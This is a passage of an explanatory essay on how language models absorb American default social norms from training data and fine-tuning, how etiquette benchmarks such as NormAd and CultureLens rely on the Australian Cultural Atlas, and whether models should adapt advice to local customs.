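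Most English training text also uses American word forms. Nayeem and Rafiei compared how often the American and British forms in 1,813 pairs appeared in six pretraining collections. The American share averaged between 73% and 87% for spelling and between 61% and 75% for vocabulary. They tested these shares against an even split, which is generous to Britain because the United States has about five times as many people. The American share looks too high mainly when the comparison includes India, Nigeria and other countries where schools teach British forms. Spelling also doesn't show whose customs a page describes, since a hotel in Jakarta may write "color" on a page about Indonesian weddings.

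### How text could produce a default

The simplest explanation is that some places supply more of the pretraining text than others. Suppose that 90 of every 100 pretraining passages about a host receiving a present come from places where hosts open it at once. The model will then predict that the host opens it at once, unless the prompt suggests a setting like those in the other ten passages. Naming Indonesia suggests such a setting, but the model has fewer of these passages to learn from, so its answer improves without becoming reliable. This imbalance could explain both the American default and the errors that remain after a user names a country.

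Researchers have shown that the training text is lopsided, but the idea that this explains the models' default norms is conjecture. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found some related evidence in their Japanese-culture study. Across 24 languages, models mentioned a wider range of countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But these languages also tend to have speakers in more countries, which could widen the range by itself.

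Another possible cause is that people seldom write down norms they take for granted. An American describing a birthday party has no reason to explain that guests expect to see their presents opened, so the story includes the habit without stating the rule or naming the country. A page about gift-giving in Indonesia is more likely to do both, especially if it is written for foreigners. A model trained on both texts could learn the American habit as what people do in general and the Indonesian one as specific to Indonesia. It would then default to the American habit when a prompt named no country, even if the two habits had appeared equally often in training.

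If people rarely write about a norm, models would also have little information about how societies differ on it. If people mostly write about norms that cause offence or argument, models should distinguish societies best on those norms. Eriksson and colleagues tentatively suggested this as the reason models were more accurate about kissing and flirting than about talking.

They also mention that models may instead have better information about purity, a moral concern that varies between societies and that psychologists link to vulgarity. A model that had learned only which societies are religious or conservative could guess where people object to kissing in public, without having seen any text about kissing there. That knowledge would help much less with reading newspapers in restaurants. Both explanations predict the same ranking of behaviours, so the ranking can't show which is right. Since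 FineWeb is public, a researcher could count how often its pages discuss each behaviour in each country, and check whether those counts predict accuracy better than the country's religiosity does. Unwritten norms remain a plausible cause, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Rules that lost their country

Some researchers tried to fill this gap by asking people to write the rules down. For the 2020 dataset Social Chemistry 101, Forbes and colleagues had crowd workers read short descriptions of everyday situations and write rules of thumb about them. The workers were largely American, white, female and college-educated. Jiang and colleagues then trained Delphi, a 2021 model, on this and similar collections. Given a short description of an action, Delphi returned a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay".

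A worker in Ohio wrote down what seemed right to her, the dataset stored it as a general rule with no country attached, and Delphi applied such rules to questions from anywhere.

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, checked whose judgments these were. They chose 300 items from Social Chemistry, favouring ones people might disagree on, such as "Telling a woman what to do". They collected 11,294 ratings of how acceptable the actions were from 612 volunteers, on a website where people can compare their answers with others'. The researchers then sorted the volunteers into groups of countries by where they had lived longest, averaged each group's ratings of each item, and correlated the averages with the dataset's labels, Delphi's verdicts and GPT-4's.

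| Group | Ratings | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
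| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Delphi agreed more with people from Baltic countries than with people from English-speaking ones, while GPT-4 agreed very slightly more with the English-speaking group. The Baltic figures deserve little weight because there were only 140 Baltic ratings for 300 items, which left more than half the items without one. GPT-4's correlation with people who currently lived in a Baltic country was also only 0.33, and that group gave only 53 ratings.

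Group size affects the whole table. The English-speaking group supplied about 28 ratings per item and the Latin American group less than one. An average over many people is less noisy than one person's opinion, so it usually correlates more strongly with a model's answers, even if the model is no closer to that group's norms. Other factors also matter, because the Confucian group had fewer ratings than Protestant Europe but agreed more with both GPT-4 and the dataset.

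Native and non-native speakers of English make a better comparison, with about 24 and 7 ratings per item. If $\alpha$ is the reliability of one person's rating, the average of $k$ ratings has a reliability of

$$R=\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

and dividing a correlation by $\sqrt{R}$ estimates what it would be without the noise in the ratings. Santy and colleagues report agreement within the two groups of 0.51 and 0.40, which can serve as rough values of $\alpha$. For Social Chemistry, the correlations of 0.76 and 0.62 then become about 0.78 and 0.68. For GPT-4, 0.71 and 0.64 become about 0.72 and 0.70. The dataset's labels still fit native speakers better, as its annotators' backgrounds would lead one to expect, but GPT-4's lean almost vanishes.

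Developers rarely list all their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much today's commercial models learned from such datasets. Social Chemistry and Delphi show how local judgments can turn into general rules, but they are not evidence that current models acquired their default this way.

### Before and after the example answers

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. American forms are also more common in public post-training datasets. Nayeem and Rafiei counted 28.9 million occurrences of their paired forms in 21 of these datasets, and 76% were American. The lowest share, 65%, was in Databricks Dolly, which company employees wrote. The highest, 90%, was in a WizardLM dataset written by a language model. Two datasets are weak evidence, but they raise the possibility that new models get part of their default from older models whose answers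 they imitate.

To see what this training changes, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put their English questions to the base and finished versions of eight models. The base versions have had only pretraining. Because base models continue text instead of answering questions, they rephrased the prompts as sentences to complete. They used normalized entropy to measure how evenly the answers were spread over countries, with 0 meaning that every answer refers to the same country and 1 meaning that the answers are spread evenly.

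In seven of the eight, the finished model's answers were less even. Entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.81 to 0.63 for Mistral-7B. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write that it fell in all the models, but their table shows a slight rise for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.70 to 0.71. Most of the finished models mentioned more countries in total. Llama-3.1-8B went from 109 to 174, even though more of its answers mentioned the United States or Japan.

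The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, allow a closer look because the institute also releases the version between these two, which has had supervised fine-tuning but no further training.

| Model | Base | After example answers | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

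All four models became more concentrated when they were trained on example answers, and later training only partly reversed this in three of them. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the fine-tuning data rather than from pretraining.

The table doesn't establish that fine-tuning created the preference. The United States was already prominent in the base models' answers, and fine-tuning generally makes a model's answers more consistent. Suppose a base model mentions Japan in 15% of its answers and every other country less often. If fine-tuning makes the model give its most likely answer more often, it will mention Japan far more, even if no example answer was about Japan. The preference would then come from pretraining, and fine-tuning would only have strengthened it. Base models' answers also tend to ramble, which could make their choice of countries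 look more balanced than it is. The table also only counts countries, so it doesn't show when a model begins to judge conduct by American norms.

Other research on Olmo-3-7B suggests that the answer may depend on the bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured a total bias proportion of 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which rose to 46.2% and then 51.5% over two later stages, but the biases it classes as deep stayed close to the level they had after pretraining. The study didn't examine social norms.

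The developer's country may matter as well. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) compared American and Chinese models and found that each group reflected the values of the country that developed it. Developers choose both the pretraining text and the example answers, so this finding doesn't show which stage of training is responsible. The pattern also doesn't seem to extend to manners, since Alibaba's Qwen had nearly as large an Anglophone default in CultureLens as Google's Gemma.

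### Does Claude's constitution carry a culture?

Anthropic also trains its models on written principles, which it calls a constitution. The first version, from 2023, was a list of short rules for choosing between two answers. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic drew them from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for an earlier chatbot. Some rules addressed culture, including one, reprinted in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), to choose the answer least likely to offend people from "a less industrialized, rich, or capitalistic nation or culture". The current version is a long explanation of the character Anthropic wants the model to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

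In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, which predates the current constitution. He took 55 questions from the World Values Survey, preferring those on which countries disagree most. He asked each question directly, five times, and also rewrote it as a request for advice. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose son has just come out.

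Claude's direct answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77. The exact order means little because, with only 52 usable questions, the margins of error overlap. But the result resembles the one for everyday norms, where the default also wasn't especially close to Americans' actual answers.

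On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was more extreme than the average of any of the 90 countries. When asked to rate how justifiable sex before marriage is from 1 to 10, it answered 10 every time, while the highest country average was 8.83. But a country can average 10 only if everyone there answers 10, so any individual who gave that answer would also be more extreme than every country's average. Comparing Claude with individual respondents would show whether its combination of answers is unusual.

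Telling Claude where the user lived had little effect on its advice. Pourdavood added "I'm writing to you from" and one of 12 countries to the requests for advice. In three quarters of the comparisons, the position implied by the advice stayed the same. When it changed, it moved towards the named country's survey average 60% of the time. In CultureLens, by contrast, naming a country greatly improved advice about manners. The two studies used different models and prompts, but a model may also adapt more readily on how to greet a colleague than on whether men make better leaders.

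Pourdavood tested whether his instructions had produced these positions by repeating the survey without the system prompt, which had told Claude to answer as a respondent. Refusals rose from 15% to 44%, but on the 33 questions that Claude answered both times, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.98, so the positions came from training, not the instructions.

Pourdavood showed that Claude has a culturally specific profile on contested moral questions, and he suspects that the constitution in particular produced it. A rule such as "choose the least discriminatory answer" has no stopping point, so a model that follows it consistently will reach the end of the scale. This mechanism is reasonable, but the study can't confirm it because it didn't include a version of Claude trained without the constitution or a model from another company. Pourdavood acknowledges that pretraining text or human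 feedback could also be responsible. It also remains open whether the constitution affects etiquette at all.

### Experiments that change the data

The clearest experiment of this kind is about political values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, each on either WildChat, a set of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers written by a language model. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

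Identical base models ended up with different stances after fine-tuning on different datasets, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

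Bhatia and colleagues then trained models on UltraFeedback, a standard set of preferred and rejected answers. They describe the effect as minimal, although one training method raised support on climate change by 27 points. The preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually take similar stances, so the model learns little about which stance to take. When the researchers trained on pairs with opposing stances, the models' positions did change. By analogy, example answers that all assume one country's manners could set a default, and preference training might not correct it if both answers in each pair assumed the same manners. But nobody has shown that norms of conduct respond to training as political stances do.

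Few experiments deal with norms themselves, and those were designed to improve models rather than explain them. Training on taarof more than doubled a small model's score, as described earlier. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that follow documented norms and correct contradictory ones. *NormViz* (2026) trained models that take both images and text on 64,288 examples of norms, and one of them improved moderately. These studies show that models can learn norms late in training, but they don't identify what produced the original judgments, because new examples can improve a model's answers whatever made them poor.

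To separate the causes, a researcher could train the same model twice on collections that differ only in the pages' countries of origin, give both versions the same example answers, and compare their default profiles. A second experiment could start from one base model and vary the nationality of the people who write the example answers. Neither appears to have been done for everyday norms, and training from scratch is expensive. A cheaper first step would be to use the released OLMo versions to collect ratings of the survey's 150 scenarios from the same model before and after training on the example answers. If the base model's ratings already resembled OLMo's American profile, the example answers couldn't have created the default, though they might still have strengthened it.

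## Whose account of local norms do the tests rely on?

Researchers could follow OLMo through its training to find out when its ratings began to reflect American norms. To judge whether its ratings for Egypt were accurate, they would also need a record of Egyptian norms, which would itself have been produced in a particular place. Most of the etiquette tests described so far rely on English-language guides that explain a country to outsiders.

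### How a line of advice became a test item

The story about Michael's empty plate goes back to a line in Cultural Atlas. Scroope, in *Egyptian Culture*, advises guests to leave a small amount of food when they finish, as a symbol of abundance and a compliment to the host. Rao and colleagues turned such lines into NormAd items as follows:

1. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the Atlas's notes on a topic, here eating in Egypt. They asked it for a rule that followed from the notes, a general value behind the rule, and a short story without place names.
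2. They told it which answer the story should have. For Michael's story the answer was "no", so he had to break the rule.
3. They used GPT-4 to check the story against the rule and the rule against the notes.
4. They showed the story and the word "Egypt" to the models they were testing. A model that found Michael's behaviour acceptable got the item wrong.

The final ruling is harsher than its source. Scroope explains how to compliment a host but doesn't claim that an empty plate offends anyone. The same list describes taking a second helping as a compliment, so an Egyptian host might be happy with a guest who eats everything and asks for more. NormAd has no answer that would rate the empty plate as slightly less gracious, as people could have done on a survey scale.

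Rao and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo for actions that are appropriate in the country but "inappropriate in other cultures", which favours customs that set a country apart. Much of ordinary politeness is the same in Cairo and Leeds, so a NormAd score is a poor measure of how often a model gets ordinary manners right.

Crowd workers from the United States, Mexico and India then checked 300 of the stories, with three workers for each. At least two of the three accepted the rule as a fair reading of the Atlas for 86% of the stories, and accepted the label for 87%. The workers compared the stories with the Atlas and the rules, so their approval is not evidence that the Atlas is right about local norms, such as whether Egyptians mind an empty plate.

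The closest thing to a local check is the small study in which students judged stories about their own countries. Their answers matched the labels well overall, but the South Korean students matched only 60% of the labels on stories where a character breaks a norm. That figure comes from a handful of stories, and either the students or the labels could have been wrong.

### An Australian guide to the world

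SBS, an Australian public broadcaster, developed the Cultural Atlas guide with International Education Services and Multicultural NSW to inform the Australian public (SBS, *The Cultural Atlas*, 2018). Its first 70 or so profiles cover the largest migrant populations in Australia, as counted in the 2016 census (Cultural Atlas, *FAQ*).

NormAd and CultureLens both use the Atlas's selection of countries, which affects their averages. Of the eight cultural groups in NormAd, African-Islamic and "West and South Asia" together supply just over half of the stories, while Latin America supplies about 9%. A guide for the Spanish public would probably have produced a different mix, and the same model would have received a different overall score.

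The Atlas is more careful than most websites about manners. According to Cultural Atlas' *Our Process*, researchers start with published sources, interview community members and revise the draft. Community members and academics then review it, SBS gives final approval, and readers can send corrections after publication. However, most contributors live in Australia, and the FAQ says that some content "may reflect an Australian context". For instance, the Indonesian profile describes Indonesians' sense of time as looser than Australians'. Elsewhere in the Egyptian profile, Scroope tells readers that an Egyptian in Australia is likely to be highly educated.

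According to Cultural Atlas, the guide is meant to describe the environment that a first-generation migrant probably knows. That description may be out of date, since someone who left Cairo in 1990 could remember table manners that young people there have since dropped.

The published sources vary in quality. Scroope's *References* (2017) lists academic articles and government reports for the Egyptian profile, but also the online etiquette guide Culture Crossing and a consultancy's country guide. Evason's *References* (2016) lists personal blogs and several business-etiquette sites for the Indonesian profile. The etiquette pages don't link individual customs to these references, so a reader can't trace the line about the plate, or the one about unopened presents, to a source.

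An Australian readership may also have influenced which customs the writers included, since they had little reason to describe customs that Australians share. If they favoured surprising ones, a model with Anglophone defaults would fail more often on the Thai profile than on a fair sample of Thai norms. This could have widened the gap that CultureLens found between Anglophone and other countries when the prompt named no country. The gap shrank when the prompt named the country, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because naming the country would also shrink a gap caused by the choice of customs. The size of the American default in CultureLens is therefore less certain, but the evidence that the default exists doesn't depend on the Atlas, because Eriksson and colleagues found it with the same 150 scenarios for every society.

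Cultural Atlas describes dominant practices, with a warning not to form expectations of individuals from them. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it records only each country's dominant account, and Arif and colleagues treat its entries as cultural preferences, not universal rules. A test item with one right answer can't convey these limits. For example, the Atlas's notes on gifts in Indonesia include separate customs for Chinese, Muslim and Hindu Indonesians. Chinese Indonesians may decline a present two or three times before accepting it, but the CultureLens item specifies only Indonesia.

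### Tests that share a source

Other tests reuse the same material. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a test in which a model chooses between a local norm and someone's personal preference. Some of its norms, like those of *Cultural Compass*, come from NormAd. The rest come from CultureAtlas, a collection drawn from Wikipedia that is separate from Cultural Atlas. Dwivedi and colleagues list 20 web pages as a sample of the sources for EtiCor++. Three are from Cultural Atlas, and eleven are from Culture Crossing, which Scroope consulted for the Egyptian profile.

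| Test | Source of the norms | Who wrote the items |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Cultural Atlas | GPT-4 Turbo |
| CultureLens | Cultural Atlas | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| PACT | NormAd and a Wikipedia-derived collection | GPT-4o, which wrote the personal preferences |
| EtiCor++ | English-language websites, including Cultural Atlas | The websites' writers, with edits by the researchers |
| Global Study of Everyday Norms | Respondents in 90 societies | The survey's researchers |

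These tests used different models and tasks, so they give separate evidence about models, but not about countries. If the Atlas is wrong about the Egyptian custom for plates, a model that is right about it can lose marks in both NormAd and CultureLens. The Atlas is also free to read online, so it may have been in a model's pretraining data. A good score could then mean that the model memorized the Atlas rather than learned the custom from many Egyptian sources.

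### Five regions for the whole world

Dwivedi and colleagues collected only pages originally written in English, partly to avoid translation errors. They list government websites among their sources, but none of the 20 sample pages comes from one. English pages about Tanzania or Japan are often written for visitors, so they are likely to cover business cards and tipping better than how cousins should treat each other.

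The researchers then sorted the customs into regions. They put Russia, Australia and New Zealand with North America and Europe, citing cultural similarity and shared history. They put Africa with the Middle East because they had too little data to separate them, and left out customs they considered too specific to certain religious or tribal practices. These two choices make the combined region look more uniform than it is.

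This grouping hides some errors in the region-guessing task. A model that mistakes a Russian custom for an American one still gets full marks, as does one that mistakes a Tanzanian custom for a Saudi one. The grouping also can't show whether a model that favours "North America and Europe" treats American norms as the default, because its answers may reflect Russian or Italian norms instead.

In the acceptability task, grouping countries into regions can leave an item without a right answer. One statement is that public displays of affection between men and women are fine in East Asia, a region that here includes Japan, China, Indonesia and Malaysia. The label is "acceptable", and all five models agreed with it. The dataset records the country behind each statement, but the prompt gave the models only the region.

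Dwivedi and colleagues classified some customs as general, meaning acceptable everywhere. These make up 41% of the statements for North America and Europe but only 19% of those for East Asia, which also complicates the comparison between regions. English pages about Western countries may list more basic courtesies, or the people who sorted the customs may have seen Western manners as universal.

The researchers report excluding the general customs from their measures of bias. But for the three smaller models, they compared the share of answers naming each region with that region's share of the whole collection, including the general customs. Excluding those customs lowers North America and Europe's share of the collection from 26.5% to 21.8%, which increases the models' apparent preference for the region.

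| Model | Reported excess of answers for North America and Europe | Excess with general customs left out of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | -2.8 points | +1.9 points |
| Gemma 2 | +3.5 points | +8.2 points |
| Phi-3.5 | +6.2 points | +10.9 points |

If the general customs really were missing from this task, Llama slightly over-chose the West instead of under-choosing it, and Phi over-chose North America and Europe the most, narrowly ahead of the Indian subcontinent. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini don't change, because the researchers gave those models equal numbers of statements from each region.

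### Asking people directly

The Global Study of Everyday Norms surveyed people about their views instead of using guidebooks. Its weakness is its convenience samples, which were made up mostly of students, though Eriksson and colleagues offer two replies.

One comparison is with nationally representative surveys. The correlations reported earlier, 0.73 to 0.85, cover belief in God, gender equality and freedom of choice.

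This is fairly strong support. If norms behave like these values, a model that knew every country's general population perfectly would still correlate with the survey averages at around 0.75. The four models' correlations were only 0.23 to 0.33, so poor sampling is unlikely to be the main reason they are low. But a correlation doesn't show a shift that is the same in every country. If students everywhere are more permissive than their elders, the survey's ratings are too lenient, and the models seem strict partly because the respondents were young.

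The other reply is that students' averages and full-sample averages were nearly identical in the 54 societies with enough students, with a correlation of 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students are also in the full sample. Let $w$ be the students' share of the sample and $\rho$ the correlation across societies between students' and non-students' averages. If both groups' averages vary equally between societies, the correlation between students and the full sample is

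$$r=\frac{w+(1-w)\rho}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2+2w(1-w)\rho}}$$

If students made up 70% of the sample, the correlation between their averages and the whole sample's would be 0.92 even if students' and non-students' averages were unrelated. A correlation of 0.98 implies that the two groups' averages correlate at about 0.8, or only about 0.4 if students made up 80% of the sample. The 0.98 shows that leaving out non-students would hardly change the survey's results. Comparing the two groups directly would better test whether they agree, but would still leave out people the survey seldom reached, such as elderly farmers.

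The survey also covers only the behaviours its researchers chose. It has no question about leaving food on a plate or opening a present, so it can't confirm or correct the Atlas on either custom.

### Models as writers and judges

The three people who checked DeepSeek's items for CultureLens rated the contrast between the two answer options 4.67 out of 5 on average, and the fit between scenarios and general values 4.53. Two raters' scores for the same item were within a point of each other 83.5% of the time. These are good results for the writing of the items, but as with NormAd, the raters took the Atlas's version of each norm as given.

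Model-written test items may contain more errors about some countries than others. For *VideoNorms* (2025), a benchmark of norms in American and Chinese television shows, people corrected candidate descriptions of the norms, changing 18% to 26% of the entries for American shows and 42% to 53% for Chinese ones. If a benchmark left such errors in, models that answered correctly would lose more points on China than on the United States, which would look like Western bias in the models. The risk is smaller for NormAd and CultureLens, because the models that wrote their items worked from a text.

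The choice of judge raises a similar concern. The two models that graded advice in CultureLens, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, are newer versions from the same families as two of the three models they graded. They might score familiar phrasing higher, although Arif and colleagues hid from them what each prompt had contained. The judges agreed with each other on 94% of all answers, more often than they agreed with human annotators, and averaging their scores wouldn't remove any habits they share. In PACT, GPT-5.4-mini helped to screen the items and was also one of the models tested on them.

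### Do the results survive rewording?

A good answer key is of little use if a model's answers depend on how the question is phrased. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind survey-style tests of models:

- **Stability:** the result reflects the model and isn't a product of the test's design.
- **Extrapolability:** a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others.
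- **Steerability:** a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

They concluded that the survey-based approach has significant limitations and called for systematic robustness checks.

The main result on everyday norms passes the stability check. Eriksson and colleagues tested each of four models with their main prompt and the two rewordings described earlier, and compression was below 1 in all 12 combinations. The result also held when they repeated part of the study after correcting a missing space in the main prompt.

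The finding that models make societies look too alike is reliable, but GPT-5's individual estimates are less so. When the researchers changed "people" to "university students", GPT-5's new estimates correlated with its old ones at only 0.73 across societies in the average scenario, compared with 0.98 for the same change in the survey data. Random variation between GPT-5's replies probably explains some of the difference, but readers still have reason to be wary of specific comparisons, such as a claim that GPT-5 rates Peru as stricter than Chile about singing on a bus.

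The models do worse on extrapolability, since they were moderately accurate about kissing but nearly useless about talking. Steerability is also weak, because naming a society made their answers only roughly resemble its norms. In all 12 combinations, the models were asked for a number in English. When Arif and colleagues changed the task from written advice to multiple choice, Gemma's Anglophone gap disappeared.

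### What a sound test would report

Some recent benchmarks publish more of what a reader needs. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell culture-specific norms from universal ones, releases all three annotators' votes on each of its 3,323 norms and flags the 85 on which they split. The votes were unanimous on 97% of the norms, but that figure excludes norms whose label fewer than two annotators accepted, which a complete record would include. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), annotators separately judge whether a response is safe and whether it is appropriate for a particular locale. They may answer "unsure" if they explain why, and the benchmark calculates their agreement for each locale and language.

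A sound test based on the story of Michael's plate would report the guide's wording and date, the model that wrote the story, and how many people living in Egypt judged it. It would also give their ages and regions, and the share who found his behaviour unacceptable. If that share were 60%, a model that answered "opinions differ" should score better than one that answered "yes". Such splits may be common, since Borah and colleagues found that people agreed least when judging situations in their own country.

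The test would also report results for several wordings and for both multiple choice and written advice. It would identify any judge related to a tested model, and count refusals. In EtiCor++, Llama declined to judge about 2,000 statements and Phi declined 144, and the researchers left these refusals out of the scores. Finally, the test would check at least some of its norms against a source that doesn't draw on the same guides, for example by asking a few hundred people in Cairo and Jakarta about plates and presents.

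## Should a model follow the norms of the place where it is used?

Even if a model knew exactly what people in Cairo thought of Michael's plate, its developers would still have to decide what it should do with that knowledge. A user may want a description of the norm, advice on living with it, or a judgment on whether it's good, and the right answer can differ for each.

One case in PACT, Borah and colleagues' test of norms against personal preferences, involves a woman from the United States who is visiting a home in Afghanistan and getting ready to go out with the family. People there expect her to wear a hijab that covers her hair, but she would rather wear a loose scarf around her neck and leave her hair uncovered.

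A model should tell every user that people in Afghanistan expect women to cover their hair outdoors, but its advice should depend on who is asking and what might happen to them. A woman visiting Afghanistan should probably cover her hair, because the Taliban government enforces laws on women's dress and her hosts could suffer for her choice. An Afghan woman in Toronto who asks about dinner with her aunt faces no such law, and she can draw on what she knows of her aunt. A model can describe the expectation accurately and advise the visitor to comply without endorsing the view that women should have to cover their hair.

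Description, advice and endorsement are less likely to conflict when the custom concerns presents. A model can report that Indonesians set presents aside, advise a host in Jakarta to do the same, and treat the custom as acceptable because it harms nobody. But "It's appropriate to cover your hair" could be a description, advice or an endorsement, and a user may mistake one for another.

### The case for adapting to the place

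People who use the same product should get equally useful answers wherever they live, but at present they don't. CultureLens showed that when a prompt names no country, models' advice fits the documented norm far more often in Anglophone scenarios than in others. A model that ignores the user's location isn't neutral, because it still applies some place's norms, and if those norms don't fit where the user lives, the user is the one who gives offence.

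In *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested models that browse websites and carry out tasks, using norms from 17 countries that native speakers from each country had checked. In one test request, a user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. Giving a clock there is associated with a phrase about sending someone off to the end, so it suggests bad luck. The agents, which used models from 2024 and earlier, recognized the problem in fewer than 10% of such requests, though models did considerably better in ordinary chat. A good agent would mention the problem before buying the clock, but should still buy it if the user replies that the friend collects clocks.

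Adapting only helps if the model is right about the place. The measures from the survey of 90 societies show how much this matters. Write $k$ for compression and $r$ for cross-cultural accuracy, and suppose the model is neither too strict nor too lenient overall. If it gave every society the true average rating, its mean squared error on a scenario would equal the variance of the survey averages. If it used its separate estimate for each society instead, its error would change by the factor

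$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(E_c-M_c)}{\mathrm{Var}(M_c)}=1+k^2-2rk$$

Adapting therefore reduces the error only when $k$ is smaller than $2r$. With the average figures from Eriksson and colleagues, the factor is about 0.98 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These values are rough because they combine averages over 150 scenarios, but they suggest that separate estimates for each society were hardly better than one good estimate for all. For kissing, where GPT-5's accuracy was 0.62, the same compression would give a factor of 0.63, a real improvement.

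Naming the country helped much more in CultureLens, which covered customs distinctive enough for a guide to mention. A model should adapt when a local custom is well documented. Otherwise, it may do better to rely on norms that most societies share and tell the user that it is unsure about the local ones.

### Why some people want one baseline

Some norms burden some of the people who live under them more than others. A strict rule about women's dress doesn't restrict men, and a rule that juniors never correct their seniors suits the seniors. Someone writing a guide to national customs may record such a rule without consulting the people it burdens.

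A model could also help a norm persist by advising millions of people to comply with it. The landlords described earlier wrongly believed that many others would refuse to rent to an unmarried couple. If a chatbot had told each of them that landlords disapprove, it would have strengthened a norm that none of them held.

However, a baseline has to come from somewhere, and the one models have now resembles their own picture of the United States. If they applied it everywhere, people in Nairobi would have to think about it much more often than people in Ohio. Withholding local advice also doesn't free the visitor in Afghanistan from the rule, and she would then learn about it later from someone less friendly. The case for a baseline is strong when a norm does serious harm or when a user asks the model to endorse it, but it's weak for table manners and gift-giving.

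### Following the person, and asking

Many people depart from their own country's customs. When human participants in Borah and colleagues' study judged situations in their own country, they chose the personal preference for themselves 34% of the time. A model that assumes a user in São Paulo will follow Brazilian custom will therefore often be wrong, even if it has the custom right.

But other people's wishes matter too. A host who has cooked all day also cares whether the guest eats. The user may not know the consequences of ignoring a norm, and won't learn them from a model that simply approves of whatever the user prefers. A model is more helpful if it explains what people will probably expect, how they might react, and how to decline gracefully.

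Another proposal is that the model should state whose norm it's applying and ask when it doesn't know. Stating the norm lets the user correct a wrong guess, and "In the United States, people usually open the present straight away" is only a few words longer than "Open it straight away". Questions are more of a nuisance, especially to someone who just wants a two-line thank-you note. Asking is worthwhile when the probability of assuming the wrong place, multiplied by the harm the mistake would do, is greater than the bother of answering. If the advice would be the same everywhere, a wrong assumption does no harm and the model shouldn't ask. An agent about to spend the user's money should ask more readily than one giving advice.

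These positions conflict less once we separate describing norms, giving advice, and judging norms. When a model describes norms, it should describe those of the place where it is used. When it gives advice, it should serve the user's interests, taking into account how others in that place will react. When it judges a norm, it needs a standard that doesn't change with the user's location.

A harder case is a father who asks how to make his adult daughter dress as the neighbours expect. The daughter has to live with the norm, but she isn't the user. Following the local norms and following the user's wishes would both favour helping him. Of the positions above, only a baseline gives the model a reason to consider her.

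### Several views, one view or the whole spread

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can accommodate people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the range of views that a society treats as acceptable (the Overton window), presents the range of reasonable answers together. A steerable model answers from one requested perspective. A distributional model gives different answers in the same proportions as a population would.

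Suppose 70% of people in a city would find an empty plate rude. An Overton-pluralistic model would answer that most hosts mind but many don't. A steerable model could answer as an older, traditional host would. A distributional model would answer "rude" in 70% of conversations and "fine" in the other 30%.

The distributional approach is useful for predicting a survey but poor for giving advice. If a share $p$ of hosts holds the majority view, a model that draws its answer at random from the same distribution will agree with a randomly chosen host with probability

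$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

For $p=0.7$ this is 58%, while a model that always gave the majority view would agree with the host 70% of the time. A guest is better off hearing the majority view and how many people share it. The model needs to know how views are distributed to give that answer, so distributional accuracy matters even when the model shouldn't imitate the distribution. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that standard post-training may make the distribution of a model's answers less like a population's.

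### Testing norms against preferences

PACT measures whether a model favors a social norm or a person's preference when the two conflict. GPT-4o wrote a preference that conflicts with each norm. For example, guests in India often wait for the host before eating, but the guest in the scenario prefers to start while the food is hot. Each scenario has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country determines the local norm. Borah and colleagues varied the actor's country and both people's ages and genders, which turned 6,640 scenarios into 318,720 test items.

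They also varied what the two people wanted:

- The actor wants the preference and the receiver wants the norm.
- The actor wants the norm and the receiver wants the preference.
- Both want the preference, and the norm remains only as the local expectation.

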